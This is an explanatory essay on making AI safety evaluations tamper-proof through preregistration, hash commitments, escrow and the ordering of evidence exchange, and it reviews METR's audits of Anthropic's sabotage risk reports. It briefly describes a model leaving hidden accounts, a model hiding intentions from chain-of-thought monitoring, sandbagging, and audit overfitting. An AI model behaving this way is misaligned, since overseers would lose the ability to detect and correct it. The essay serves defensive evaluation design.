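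Their main recommendation is that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. They would also cap private testing, for example at three variants per provider at a time. An evaluator could apply the same rule to safety tests by logging every run on its tasks, whoever asked for it. The evaluator can't log what the developer does on its own computers, so the "earlier trials" entry in the table relies on the developer's honesty.

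### PREP-Eval, a protocol in six phases

Others had already recommended preregistration for AI evaluations, and the AI Security Institute uses it. But in *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) found few details on how to do it. Their protocol has six phases, shown here for the 200-task case.

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluator first states why it is testing, for instance to inform a decision about release, and only then what it will measure. It also lists its resources, constraints and foreseeable problems.
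2. **Evaluation design.** It surveys the available methods, chooses one, justifies the choice and specifies the analysis. If no suitable tasks exist, it may have to go back and change its goals.
3. **Project plan.** It drafts a timeline and a budget, circulates the plan for comment, and files everything so far in a time-stamped repository. The filing can be public, or open only to selected outsiders such as a review board.
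4. **Data collection.** It runs a pilot, fixes and documents any problems, and then runs the full 200 tasks and cleans the data.
5. **Data analysis.** It looks through the results for unexpected patterns, carries out the planned analysis, and checks the assumptions behind it.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It draws conclusions, notes what went wrong, and files a final report next to the original plan with an explanation of every deviation.

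The sequence of phases in Carro and colleagues' protocol, each with documented outputs, follows CRISP-DM, a process that a consortium created for data-mining projects in the late 1990s. CRISP-DM assumes that the data mostly exist already, so it gives little guidance on designing experiments. Carro and colleagues also drew on software testing, where analysis and planning come first. Most software can be tested against a specification, but nobody has a full specification of what a language model can do. The idea of repeated cycles came from red teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Under the protocol, red teams estimate how likely and how harmful each problem is, instead of just finding as many problems as possible. Preregistration itself comes from medicine, psychology and other experimental sciences.

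The protocol has two gaps when it is used for a test that a developer and an evaluator will argue over. In phase 5, the evaluator explores the data and may adjust its analysis plan before running the planned analysis. The final report should disclose the change, but by then the evaluator has seen which way the adjustment moves the score. Running the planned analysis first and exploring afterwards would be safer. Carro and colleagues also don't say how to turn results into deployment decisions, so the developer and evaluator have to add the last row of the table themselves.

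A developer could also run a test in secret and only then file the plan for it. Carro and colleagues argue that outside comments on the filed plan discourage this, because reviewers may demand changes that can't be made to a finished study. An evaluator that keeps its tasks hidden is better protected, because the developer can't run the test in advance.

Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to five published studies and one hypothetical case. This is a reasonable check that it fits different kinds of evaluation, but it can't show whether evaluators who use it report their results more honestly. The researchers consider the protocol a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods, and most useful when the results will serve as evidence in an audit or a high-stakes decision.

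### What happened in medicine and psychology

Medicine has much longer experience with registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their outcomes before publication.

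Selection could account for much of this difference. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which their researchers might have presented as the main result if they hadn't already named a different one. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether a benefit was harder to show in the later trials because more of them compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos had hardly changed (60% before, 64% after).

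But the registered trials were also the later ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the Institute became more involved in running trials. In addition, 18 of the 25 registered trials began before 2000, so their investigators had probably designed them before registration became routine. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

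Psychology has a stricter version called a Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 randomly chosen standard articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and her colleagues think less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both could plausibly explain part of the gap. However, researchers chose whether to use the format, and may have used it for riskier hypotheses.

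A Registered Report also combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so the comparison doesn't show what the plan achieves alone. Plain preregistration has a weaker record. In 193 psychology studies that were preregistered without that promise, the average share of positive results was 69%, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, though. This is a reason for AI evaluations to include both an agreement to publish and a fixed analysis, as in the table, instead of relying on the plan alone.

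Researchers can also register a plan and then ignore it. For the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes reported in 67 trials with those specified beforehand. These were all the trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and 58 of them had undeclared discrepancies. Across the 67 trials, researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new.

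The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals rejected every letter they received, although all five had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had breached. COMPare had no unregistered trials to compare with, so its results can't show whether registration reduced switching. The team also didn't judge whether the switches made treatments look better. But without the registered plans, the team could not have found the switches.

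This checking took COMPare between one and seven hours per trial, and AI safety researchers may not do it unprompted. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With ten papers and one coder, the true share could still be as high as 28%. To avoid relying on volunteers, a developer and an evaluator could preregister the name of a third party who will compare the preregistration with the final report.

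### Whether developers' public promises stay fixed

AI developers already publish one kind of advance commitment. Their safety frameworks state which capabilities would count as dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. A preregistration might refer to one of these frameworks for its threshold, but this is only safe if the developer leaves the framework unchanged or announces any changes.

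In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. A change was material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was. It was silent if someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would not learn about it. Eight revisions came with an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, which required the account to identify the commitment and the direction of change, 64% of these changes were silent. Under a lenient standard, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment, 30% were silent.

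Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under the strict standard, developers made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once referred to "substantially accelerating" progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version compared progress with unspecified "historical rates", while the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels.

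The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who designed the coding rules, settled disputes without an independent human coder. The coders often disagreed about whether an account had fully or partly announced a change. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, the strict rate was 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes for the same sample. The silent share also depends on how finely one divides the text, and falls to 49% if one counts whole sections.

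Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the data don't show whether developers changed thresholds after seeing test results. A framework is also a general policy that a company may have good reasons to revise, while a preregistration covers a single test. Even so, a preregistration should quote the threshold and give the framework's version and date, rather than say that the evaluator will judge the model "against the developer's current framework".

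California requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog stating how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that neither ensures readers can find each change, and proposes that developers list every change and its direction. A redline, a marked-up copy showing all edits, would also work. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which had 86 material changes.

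### Dangers that nobody planned to test for

The main objection to preregistration in safety work is that the worst dangers may be ones nobody thought to write down. Suppose the evaluator notices during the 200 tasks that the model, after taking over a target computer, leaves behind a hidden account it could use later. No task required this, and the scoring rule doesn't count it. If the evaluator followed its plan and reported only the number of solved tasks, it would leave out its most important finding.

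Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators can still deviate from a preregistered plan if they explain why, because preregistration only shows which decisions they made in advance. Some evidence also suggests that planning in advance doesn't make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports well above standard papers for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But they rated finished papers, so they couldn't tell whether a fixed plan had led someone to overlook a discovery.

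The reply is convincing if the evaluator has time and money left for exploring. A contract that pays only for the 200 planned runs will discourage exploration, even if the protocol permits it. The evaluator could reserve some of its budget and some tasks for unplanned work, so that exploring doesn't use up the tasks meant for the planned test.

When the plan itself has to change, the evaluator can file a dated amendment. It should state:

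- what the evaluator is changing and why
- which results the person proposing the change had already seen
- the score under both the old rule and the new one, if any results already exist

If the ten broken tasks were found before the evaluator had scored anything, an amendment dropping them would raise little suspicion. If the evaluator had already counted 29 successes, readers would need to see the success rate both with the broken tasks (14.5%) and without them (15.3%). COMPare similarly counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had disclosed the switch. Its team also added two measures late in the project and told readers that it had not planned them.

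The final report should label planned and unplanned findings separately, because they support different conclusions. An unplanned finding can refute a claim that the model cannot do something. If the developer had claimed that its model never leaves hidden accounts, one verified case would disprove the claim, however many logs the evaluator had searched to find it. But an unplanned finding is weak evidence that a model is safe or of how often it behaves in a certain way. An evaluator that searches 200 logs for 50 kinds of bad behaviour will probably find that at least one kind never appears, and could report its absence as evidence of safety. To estimate how often the model leaves hidden accounts, the evaluator should preregister a new test and run the model on tasks that were not used in the discovery.

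## Sealing a document so that it cannot be changed later

A preregistration is only useful if its author can't quietly edit it after seeing the results. Publishing it would prevent this, but the evaluator in the 200-task case needs to keep its tasks secret, and the developer may not want to show its claim before the evaluator has settled its plan. The sealing step solves this with a cryptographic commitment.

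### How a commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, and changing one comma gives a completely different value. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the value to the file, or to find two files that share a value.

To seal a document, its author generates a salt, which is a long random string, and computes

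c = H(salt, document)

where H is the hash function and c is the commitment. The author publishes c and keeps the salt and the document private. To open the commitment, the author hands over both, and anyone can apply H to them and compare the result with c.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties that a commitment c needs. It is hiding if c reveals nothing about the document, and binding if the document's author cannot feasibly open the same c to two different documents.

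In the 200-task case, the developer writes down its claim of "fewer than 15%", adds a salt and publishes the commitment. The evaluator does the same with its 200 tasks, their solutions and the scoring rule. The developer opens its claim only after both commitments are public. In this procedure, called commit-reveal, every party publishes a commitment before anyone opens a document. This prevents the developer from raising its 15% to 25%, and the evaluator from dropping easy tasks after learning the developer's threshold. After the test, the evaluator shows its task list and salt to an agreed checker, who confirms that the evaluator ran the tasks it sealed.

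The two sides have to agree on an exact file format, because even an extra space will make the check fail. In Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws that its models have found, for example, each entry is the hash of a document with its fields in a fixed order and no spaces between them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The author must also keep the salt safe, since without it nobody can open the commitment.

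### Why a short answer needs a salt

*Commitments*, a set of university lecture slides by Everts, uses the example of rock-paper-scissors played over the phone. If Alice sends Bob the hash of her move, H("rock"), he can hash all three possible moves, see which one matches, and choose the move that beats hers. If she hashes a random string together with her move, he would have to guess the string as well.

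A developer that seals only the words "below threshold" has the same problem, because the evaluator can hash "below threshold" and "above threshold" and see which one matches. Sealing the exact number of solved tasks is hardly better, since a laptop can hash all 201 possible answers in well under a second. With a 32-byte salt, each answer has 2^256 possible inputs to the hash, far too many to try.

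*Foresight Arena* (2026), a contest for AI agents that forecast real events, uses a salt of this length. Each agent hashes the round number, its probabilities and the salt, and submits the hash before a deadline. But the published formula leaves out the agent's identity. Unless the software rejects duplicates, an agent could copy a rival's hash, wait for the rival to reveal its forecasts and salt, and then submit them as its own. Evaluators who seal findings about the same model should therefore include their names in the sealed files.

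Binding depends on the strength of the hash function. Everts says that Alice must not be able to find a second input with the same hash as her first. Because Alice writes both inputs, she must also be unable to find any two that match, which is a much easier search. For a well-designed 256-bit hash, it takes about 2^128 attempts instead of 2^256, which is still infeasible. With a weak function, an author can cheat. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, a programming exercise, shows how to prepare many starting points that all lead to one hash, publish that hash as a "prediction" of a season's baseball scores, and write the prediction after the games. The forged file needs meaningless filler to produce the published hash, so a strict format makes the forgery harder to hide.

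### Opening one task without the others

Suppose the developer disputes the scoring of a single task. If the evaluator sealed all its tasks in one file, it would have to open the whole file to prove what that task said. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four tasks, the evaluator gives each task its own salt and computes

h₁ = H(salt₁, task₁), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

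root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

It publishes only the root. To open task 3, it reveals that task, salt₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The checker computes h₃ from the task and its salt, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the published root. The checker learns nothing about tasks 1, 2 and 4. Task 4 needs its own salt because the checker sees h₄ and could otherwise test guesses about the task against it.

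To prove that one of 200 tasks was in the sealed set, the evaluator has to reveal that task and at most eight hashes from the hash tree. The same tree supports spot checks. If the evaluator replaced 20 of the 200 tasks after sealing them, an outsider who compared ten randomly chosen sealed tasks with the test logs would have about a 66% chance of catching at least one replacement. The check would expose those ten tasks.

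### How a sealed document can still mislead

A developer that is unsure of the result could seal two documents, one predicting that the model will solve "fewer than 15%" of the tasks and the other "fewer than 25%". Both commitments are valid, but if the model solves 43 tasks, or 21.5%, the developer can open the second and leave the first sealed.

A public register should list every commitment under its author's name and the number of the evaluation, and unregistered commitments shouldn't count. If a party replaces a document, the old entry should stay visible, and the party should have to reveal the old document at the end. Anthropic's ledger meets the first of these two requirements, since Anthropic says it never removes a hash and marks withdrawn entries as withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell what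 it had claimed. That may be reasonable for a software flaw that turned out not to exist, but for a safety claim it would defeat the purpose of the commitment.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, has a related rule for tests. Each audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. An auditor therefore can't start ten audits and treat the most favourable one as if it were the only one.

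After a bad score, the developer may refuse to open its sealed claim and say that it has lost the salt. The parties should agree beforehand on an opening date and on what happens if someone misses it. Blockchain Academy's *Commit Reveal* notes that such schemes can include a punishment for failing to reveal in time. In the 200-task case, an unopened claim could count as refuted, and the evaluator could lose the right to publish a score if it won't show its sealed list to the checker.

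The consequence of a missing commitment has to suit the incentives of the party who should have made it. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends sealed evidence for disputes over who owns an AI model, and treats a case as inconclusive if a valid earlier commitment is missing. That rule works when the claimant wants to prove something, but a developer facing a bad score might welcome an inconclusive result.

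The opening date should also be unambiguous. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published hashes of reports on flaws that Anthropic's new model had found, and promised to open each report within 135 days of telling the affected party (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). When Anthropic launched its larger ledger in May, its general policy combined a 90-day window with a 45-day wait after a fix and several exceptions. Almost three weeks later, Garrity counted ten findings past the 90-day mark that Anthropic had not revealed (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but his complaint that the policy makes the real deadline hard to determine seems fair.

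A hash shows that a document hasn't changed since its author computed the hash, but not when that was. Anthropic (2026) takes the "date committed" on its ledger from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. If a developer used such dates in a dispute over a test, readers would have to trust the records that were in question.

A timestamping service solves this by signing the hash together with the time it arrived. The service never receives the document. A post on a public mailing list can serve much the same purpose. The day after Anthropic announced its ledger, Coopersmith (2026) copied the ledger's headline figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, creating a dated copy that Anthropic doesn't control. He could have copied the hashes in the same way.

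Software developers' usual tools give weaker evidence of dates. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked five preregistration files with SHA-256 hashes and git tags, which each label one saved state of a project. Readers can fetch the tagged files and recompute the hashes. But a project's owner can move a tag and choose the date on a saved state, so a sceptic would want a copy of the hashes dated by someone else.

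Dates matter most when an answer is about to become public. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research-level mathematics questions in *First Proof* (2026) to test AI systems, and posted the answers in encrypted form. Scientific American reported that the answers would be decrypted just before midnight on 13 February. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it shared its own attempts at midnight Pacific time on 14 February. A solver can publish a hash of its work before the deadline to show that it didn't copy the answers. However, the hash wouldn't show how many attempts the solver had discarded, and OpenAI says that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts to present.

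A developer could seal a vague claim, such as "the model poses no significant cyber risk", and decide what it meant after seeing the score. Nobody can ask for a clearer version while the document is sealed, so the parties should agree on a template beforehand, with a field for each item in the preregistration table and a rule that an empty field voids the claim. In the watermarking procedure, the commitment has to cover the detection method, the threshold, the calibration procedure and a fingerprint of the model, so that the auditor has nothing left to interpret.

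Sealing a document does not show that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their hashes prove nothing about the contents of the sealed files, which "could be empty". A developer that ran nine earlier trials could seal a document that lists only four. To catch this, someone would have to check the list against other evidence, such as the developer's computing logs.

Anthropic pays for checks of this kind on part of its ledger. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. But Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to software maintainers, 3,225 of them directly, without the same independent check. All 7,349 ledger entries have a hash, so readers can't use the hash to tell which findings an outsider has confirmed.

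Even true content can mislead if its author knew too much when sealing it. Luck and colleagues trained a model that scored over 99% on an audit but under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The commitment correctly showed that the model hadn't changed, but the audit score was misleading because the provider had seen the audit data before committing to the model.

A commitment also doesn't stop its author from showing the document to someone early. Ethereum Blog's *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015) points out that the recipient can check the leaked document against the public hash. If one of the evaluator's employees leaked the 200 tasks to the developer, the employee could therefore prove that the tasks were genuine. Sealing can make a leak more valuable, so the evaluator still has to limit who holds the tasks and the salts.

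### A commit-reveal scheme for AI judges

Developers often have one language model score another's answers. Knowing which model wrote an answer may affect the judge's score, and outsiders can't check an operator's claim that its judges didn't know. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose commit-reveal as a solution. The judge scores an anonymous answer and puts a salted hash of the score on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers can share. The answering model reveals its identity only after this. The judge then reveals its score, and a program on the blockchain checks it against the hash.

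To show that such a scheme is needed, they had three models answer 58 questions, half of them factual and half political or about preferences. Seven judge models scored the stored answers both with and without the author's name, and no model judged its own answers. These were some of the changes when the judge learned the name:

| Judge | Author of the answers | Questions | Number of questions | Change in score | p-value |
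|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | Sarvam M | The "chip war" | Not given | +7.00 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 32B | Sarvam M | The "chip war" | Not given | +5.20 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT OSS 120B | Political | 9 | +1.56 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT OSS 120B | Political and preference | 18 | +0.94 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | GPT OSS 120B | Factual | 29 | +1.41 | 0.031 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if names had no effect. Each of these results would pass the usual 5% standard on its own, but they come from a set of 36 tests. Pardasani and Singh tested 18 pairs of judge and author (seven judges and three authors, leaving out models judging themselves) on each half of the question set. Three of the 36 p-values were below 5%. If names never mattered and the tests were independent, three or more would fall below 5% about 27% of the time. A standard correction for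 36 tests requires a p-value below 0.0014, and none of them meets it.

The results for smaller groups of questions are weaker still. The largest change, GLM 5.1's 7 points, comes from a subset of at most 17 political questions. Over all 29 political and preference questions, that judge's change for the same author falls to 2.69 points (p = 0.12). Pardasani and Singh also define the gap as the anonymous score minus the named one, but they describe a positive gap as a rise when the judge learns the name. They call the work a pilot and say it needs larger samples. Judges may well favour certain names, but this experiment doesn't establish it, and hiding the name is an easy precaution either way.

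The blockchain adds little here. Pardasani and Singh ran theirs on Anvil, software that simulates a ledger for development, so their demonstration tests the program's logic but gives no independent evidence of dates. A public blockchain would provide that evidence and make it hard for one operator to delete or backdate an entry. For a handful of known parties, a signed timestamp and a register that outsiders copy would do the same. Neither approach can show that the judge was blind to the author's identity. The operator could privately tell the judge the author's name, or run the judge ten times and commit only the score they like. As Pardasani and Singh acknowledge, the judge might also recognise the author from the writing style.

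A blockchain makes more sense for a contest like *Foresight Arena*, where the entrants may not know each other and software has to enforce the deadline, than for a developer and an evaluator who have signed an agreement.

### When a trusted third party is enough

The two sides could also send their documents, unhashed, to a third party they both trust, such as a university department or a law firm, which would release them on an agreed date. Unlike a hash, the third party can read each document on arrival and return one that is vague or incomplete, refuse a second version, and release a document even if its author no longer wants it released.

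But the holder can also leak a document or give in to pressure from one side, and outsiders have to trust that it released what it received. This arrangement is enough when the holder has the trust of both sides and the eventual readers, gains nothing from the result, and can safely read the documents. These conditions probably hold for the developer's one-page claim, but they may not hold for the evaluator's 200 tasks, since every extra copy is another chance for the tasks to reach the developer, and some cyber tasks could be dangerous if leaked.

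A document's author can sometimes hold it without a third party. For the Ramanujan Challenge, a mathematics test for AI systems, Ramanujan Machine (2026) kept the known proofs encrypted for an initial period. The organisers had little to gain from changing a proof, so entrants mainly needed assurance that nobody would see the answers early. By contrast, a developer whose release depends on an evaluation score has a much stronger motive to alter its claim.

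For a high-stakes test, the parties can combine the two methods with almost no extra work. Each party publishes a timestamped hash of its document and deposits the document and salt with the holder. If the holder swaps the document, the replacement will fail the hash check, and the author can't stop the holder from opening the original. If the tasks are too sensitive to entrust to a single holder, the evaluator can leave an encrypted copy with one organisation and the key with another.

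## Choosing the order in which evidence is exchanged

Even after the developer and the evaluator have sealed their documents, one of them has to disclose its document first. The order matters more if they have sealed nothing, because whoever goes second can read the other's document before writing its own. They have four orders to choose from.

| Order | Who can tailor what | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
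| Developer first | The evaluator can pick its tests and doubts to fit the case, and the case may anchor it. The developer cannot fit the case to the tests | The evaluator needs the case to know what to test, and has no stake in the result |
| Evaluator first | The developer can reword its claim, retrain the model, or repair only what the tests would catch | The aim is to get flaws fixed or a standard met |
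| Simultaneous | Neither side can tailor, but the documents may answer different questions | The sides distrust each other and have already agreed on the questions |
| Staged: both seal, both open, both reply | Each side can tailor only its reply, which readers can compare with the original | The decision is important enough to justify the extra weeks |

A regulator that sets requirements has to disclose them first, because nobody can comply with a secret rule. An evaluator hired to help the developer fix its model can also reasonably show its tests first. But the results of those tests become misleading if someone later presents them as a measurement.

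### Ten pathways, two of them weak

Suppose a safety case covers ten risk pathways, the routes by which a model could cause serious harm, and includes an argument that each one is closed. Two of these arguments are weak. The evaluator has time to probe four pathways and picks them at random.

If the developer commits to its case first, the evaluator misses both weak pathways only when all four of its picks fall among the eight sound ones. There are 210 ways to choose four pathways from ten, and 70 ways to choose four from eight, so

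P(at least one weak pathway probed) = 1 − 70/210 = 2/3

Now suppose the developer sees the list of four before it finalises the case. It checks those four and rewords or patches any that are weak, so the evaluator finds nothing wrong, whichever four it drew. But in 87% of draws, at least one weak pathway remains in the case, because the developer had no reason to check the other six.

A patch may improve safety, but readers can then no longer infer anything from the sample about the rest of the case. When the developer has committed first, finding one weak pathway among the four sampled is a reason to worry about the other six. Finding four sound ones is modest evidence that the rest are sound, since this would happen only about 2% of the time if five of the ten pathways were weak, but a third of the time if two were. If the developer saw the list of sampled pathways before committing and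 patched those four, they would look sound even if all ten arguments had been weak.

The example assumes that:

- the evaluator really does draw at random, and the developer cannot guess the draw
- a probe always exposes a weak argument (if it did so only half the time, the chance of finding one would fall from 67% to 37%)
- the developer has time to patch a pathway between seeing the list and the test
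- the ten pathways are the right ten

A random draw also makes no use of what the evaluator could learn from reading the case. Suppose the evaluator reads the case and correctly sets aside four pathways as sound. It then picks four from the remaining six, two of which are weak, and its chance of probing at least one weak pathway rises to 93%. But if a persuasive passage leads it to set aside one of the weak pathways by mistake, the chance falls back to 67%, and if it sets aside both, the chance is zero. The evaluator can hedge by drawing two pathways at random before it reads the case and choosing the other two afterwards. The two random picks will include a weak pathway 38% of the time, however misleading the case is.

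### Why somebody always sends last

Two parties who email each other files can't exchange them simultaneously. One email arrives first, and its recipient can read it before deciding whether to send anything back. Splitting the documents into pieces and taking turns doesn't solve this, because one side will still receive everything it needs before it has sent everything it owes.

Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no fixed procedure can guarantee fairness when two parties sign a contract without outside help, and Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner extended the result to exchanges in general in 1999.

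Hash commitments stop the developer from rewriting its safety case, but the developer can still read the evaluator's plan, see that the evaluator intends to probe a weak pathway, and refuse to open its own document. The evaluator has then revealed its plan without seeing the safety case in return, and the developer can prepare for the next attempt.

As a partial remedy, both sides can encrypt their documents, swap the encrypted files, and then take turns releasing their keys one bit at a time. If one side stops, the other is only one bit behind and needs about twice as much computation to find the rest of the key. This is fair only if both sides have similar computing power. If the developer stops when it can find the rest of the evaluator's key in an hour, an evaluator with a thousandth of the developer's computing power would need about 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks, to find the rest of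 the developer's key.

Escrow is simpler. Each side sends its document to a third party, who waits until both have arrived, checks them against the published hashes, and releases them together. If one document is missing at the deadline, the third party returns the other unopened and announces who failed to deliver. The third party doesn't have to judge the documents, and doesn't even see them if the two sides swap encrypted files directly and deposit only the keys. In the late 1990s, N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner designed "optimistic" versions, in which the third party acts only if one side defaults.

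### How courts order experts' reports

Civil courts have long faced the same choice, because each side in a lawsuit may hire its own expert. In England and Wales, the practice direction for larger cases allows a judge to order the sides to exchange reports on liability simultaneously and reports on the amount of damages sequentially. The usual reason for simultaneous exchange is that it stops either expert from shaping an opinion to fit the other's. Sequential exchange suits damages because the claimant has put forward particular figures, and a second report is more useful if it responds to them.

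According to the guide to England's Commercial Court, exchanging expert reports in sequence can save time and money, because the second expert can concentrate on the points in dispute instead of guessing at them, and needn't repeat undisputed facts. The guide says this works especially well for forensic accountants and experts on foreign law. Under the Civil Justice Council's 2014 guidance, the second expert's report should say which background facts and assumptions the expert accepts, deal only with material differences, and reconcile its figures with the first expert's.

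After the exchange, the judge can direct the experts to meet and then write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they don't, and why. Their discussion can't be mentioned at trial unless the parties agree, so an expert can concede a point without having it quoted there. Lawyers may not instruct their experts to avoid agreement. A party that fails to disclose its expert's report can't rely on it at trial without the court's permission, which gives both sides a reason to disclose.

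American federal courts use something close to the staged order by default. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires both sides to disclose their experts' reports at least 90 days before trial. Each side then has 30 days to answer the other side's reports with rebuttal evidence, unless the judge or the parties set a different timetable.

These rules come from the experience of judges and lawyers, not from experiments on which order gives more accurate reports. They also work partly because a judge enforces the deadlines and, in England, because an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the paying client. AI evaluators lack these safeguards. More importantly, experts in a lawsuit mostly argue about past events, so an expert who sees the other side's report first can tailor an opinion to it but can't change what happened. A developer that learns the evaluator's plan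 can retrain the model, so the preregistration has to name the exact version.

### Opponents who design the test together

Scientists in a dispute sometimes agree on a test before anyone runs it, a practice called adversarial collaboration. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. In the 1980s they designed a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as a neutral third party. Much of the conflict came from a procedural detail that neither would easily have found from the other's published papers. Erez's experimenters had assigned goals curtly, while Latham's had explained the reason for them, and an assigned goal with a reason worked about as well as one that people had helped to set.

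A developer and an evaluator could have the same kind of dispute over elicitation, where a difference in prompts or tools can look like a difference in the model. If they agree on the prompts and tools beforehand, the score is harder to dismiss. But the developer then also learns how the evaluator will test, so the tasks should stay hidden.

People who agree on a test in advance can still disagree about what the result means. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, advocates of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, and researchers with no stake in either tested 256 people. Some predictions of both theories failed, but supporters of each continued to dispute how much the failures damaged the theories.

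### What developers and reviewers have actually done

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a cross-evaluation, in which each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models. The models were already public, so neither company could adjust them for the exercise. The exchange was simultaneous in that both reports came out on the same day, so neither company could write its report in response to the other's published one. But neither company sealed a prediction about its own models first, so there were no prior claims for the tests to refute. Each company had also developed its tests while working on its own models, which makes comparisons between the two sets of models hard to interpret. Each also had some reason to soften its criticism, because it expected the other to test its models in return.

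METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have followed a different order, with METR working each time from a report that Anthropic had already written. METR's *Updates* page lists five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft of the report. Soon afterwards Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review, so METR had two assessments from inside Anthropic while forming its own.

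METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to silently hide a relevant capability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. This works like a small-scale simultaneous exchange, since employees who haven't read the official answers can't repeat them. By publication, METR had interviewed only one such employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

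Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant ones to 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new.

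The next review took three weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared its report on 11 February, METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR updated its review the next day. Because of the revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of the significant issues, METR had asked for the report to state more clearly, ideally in testable form, which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, and METR wants to replace that right with a right to redact.

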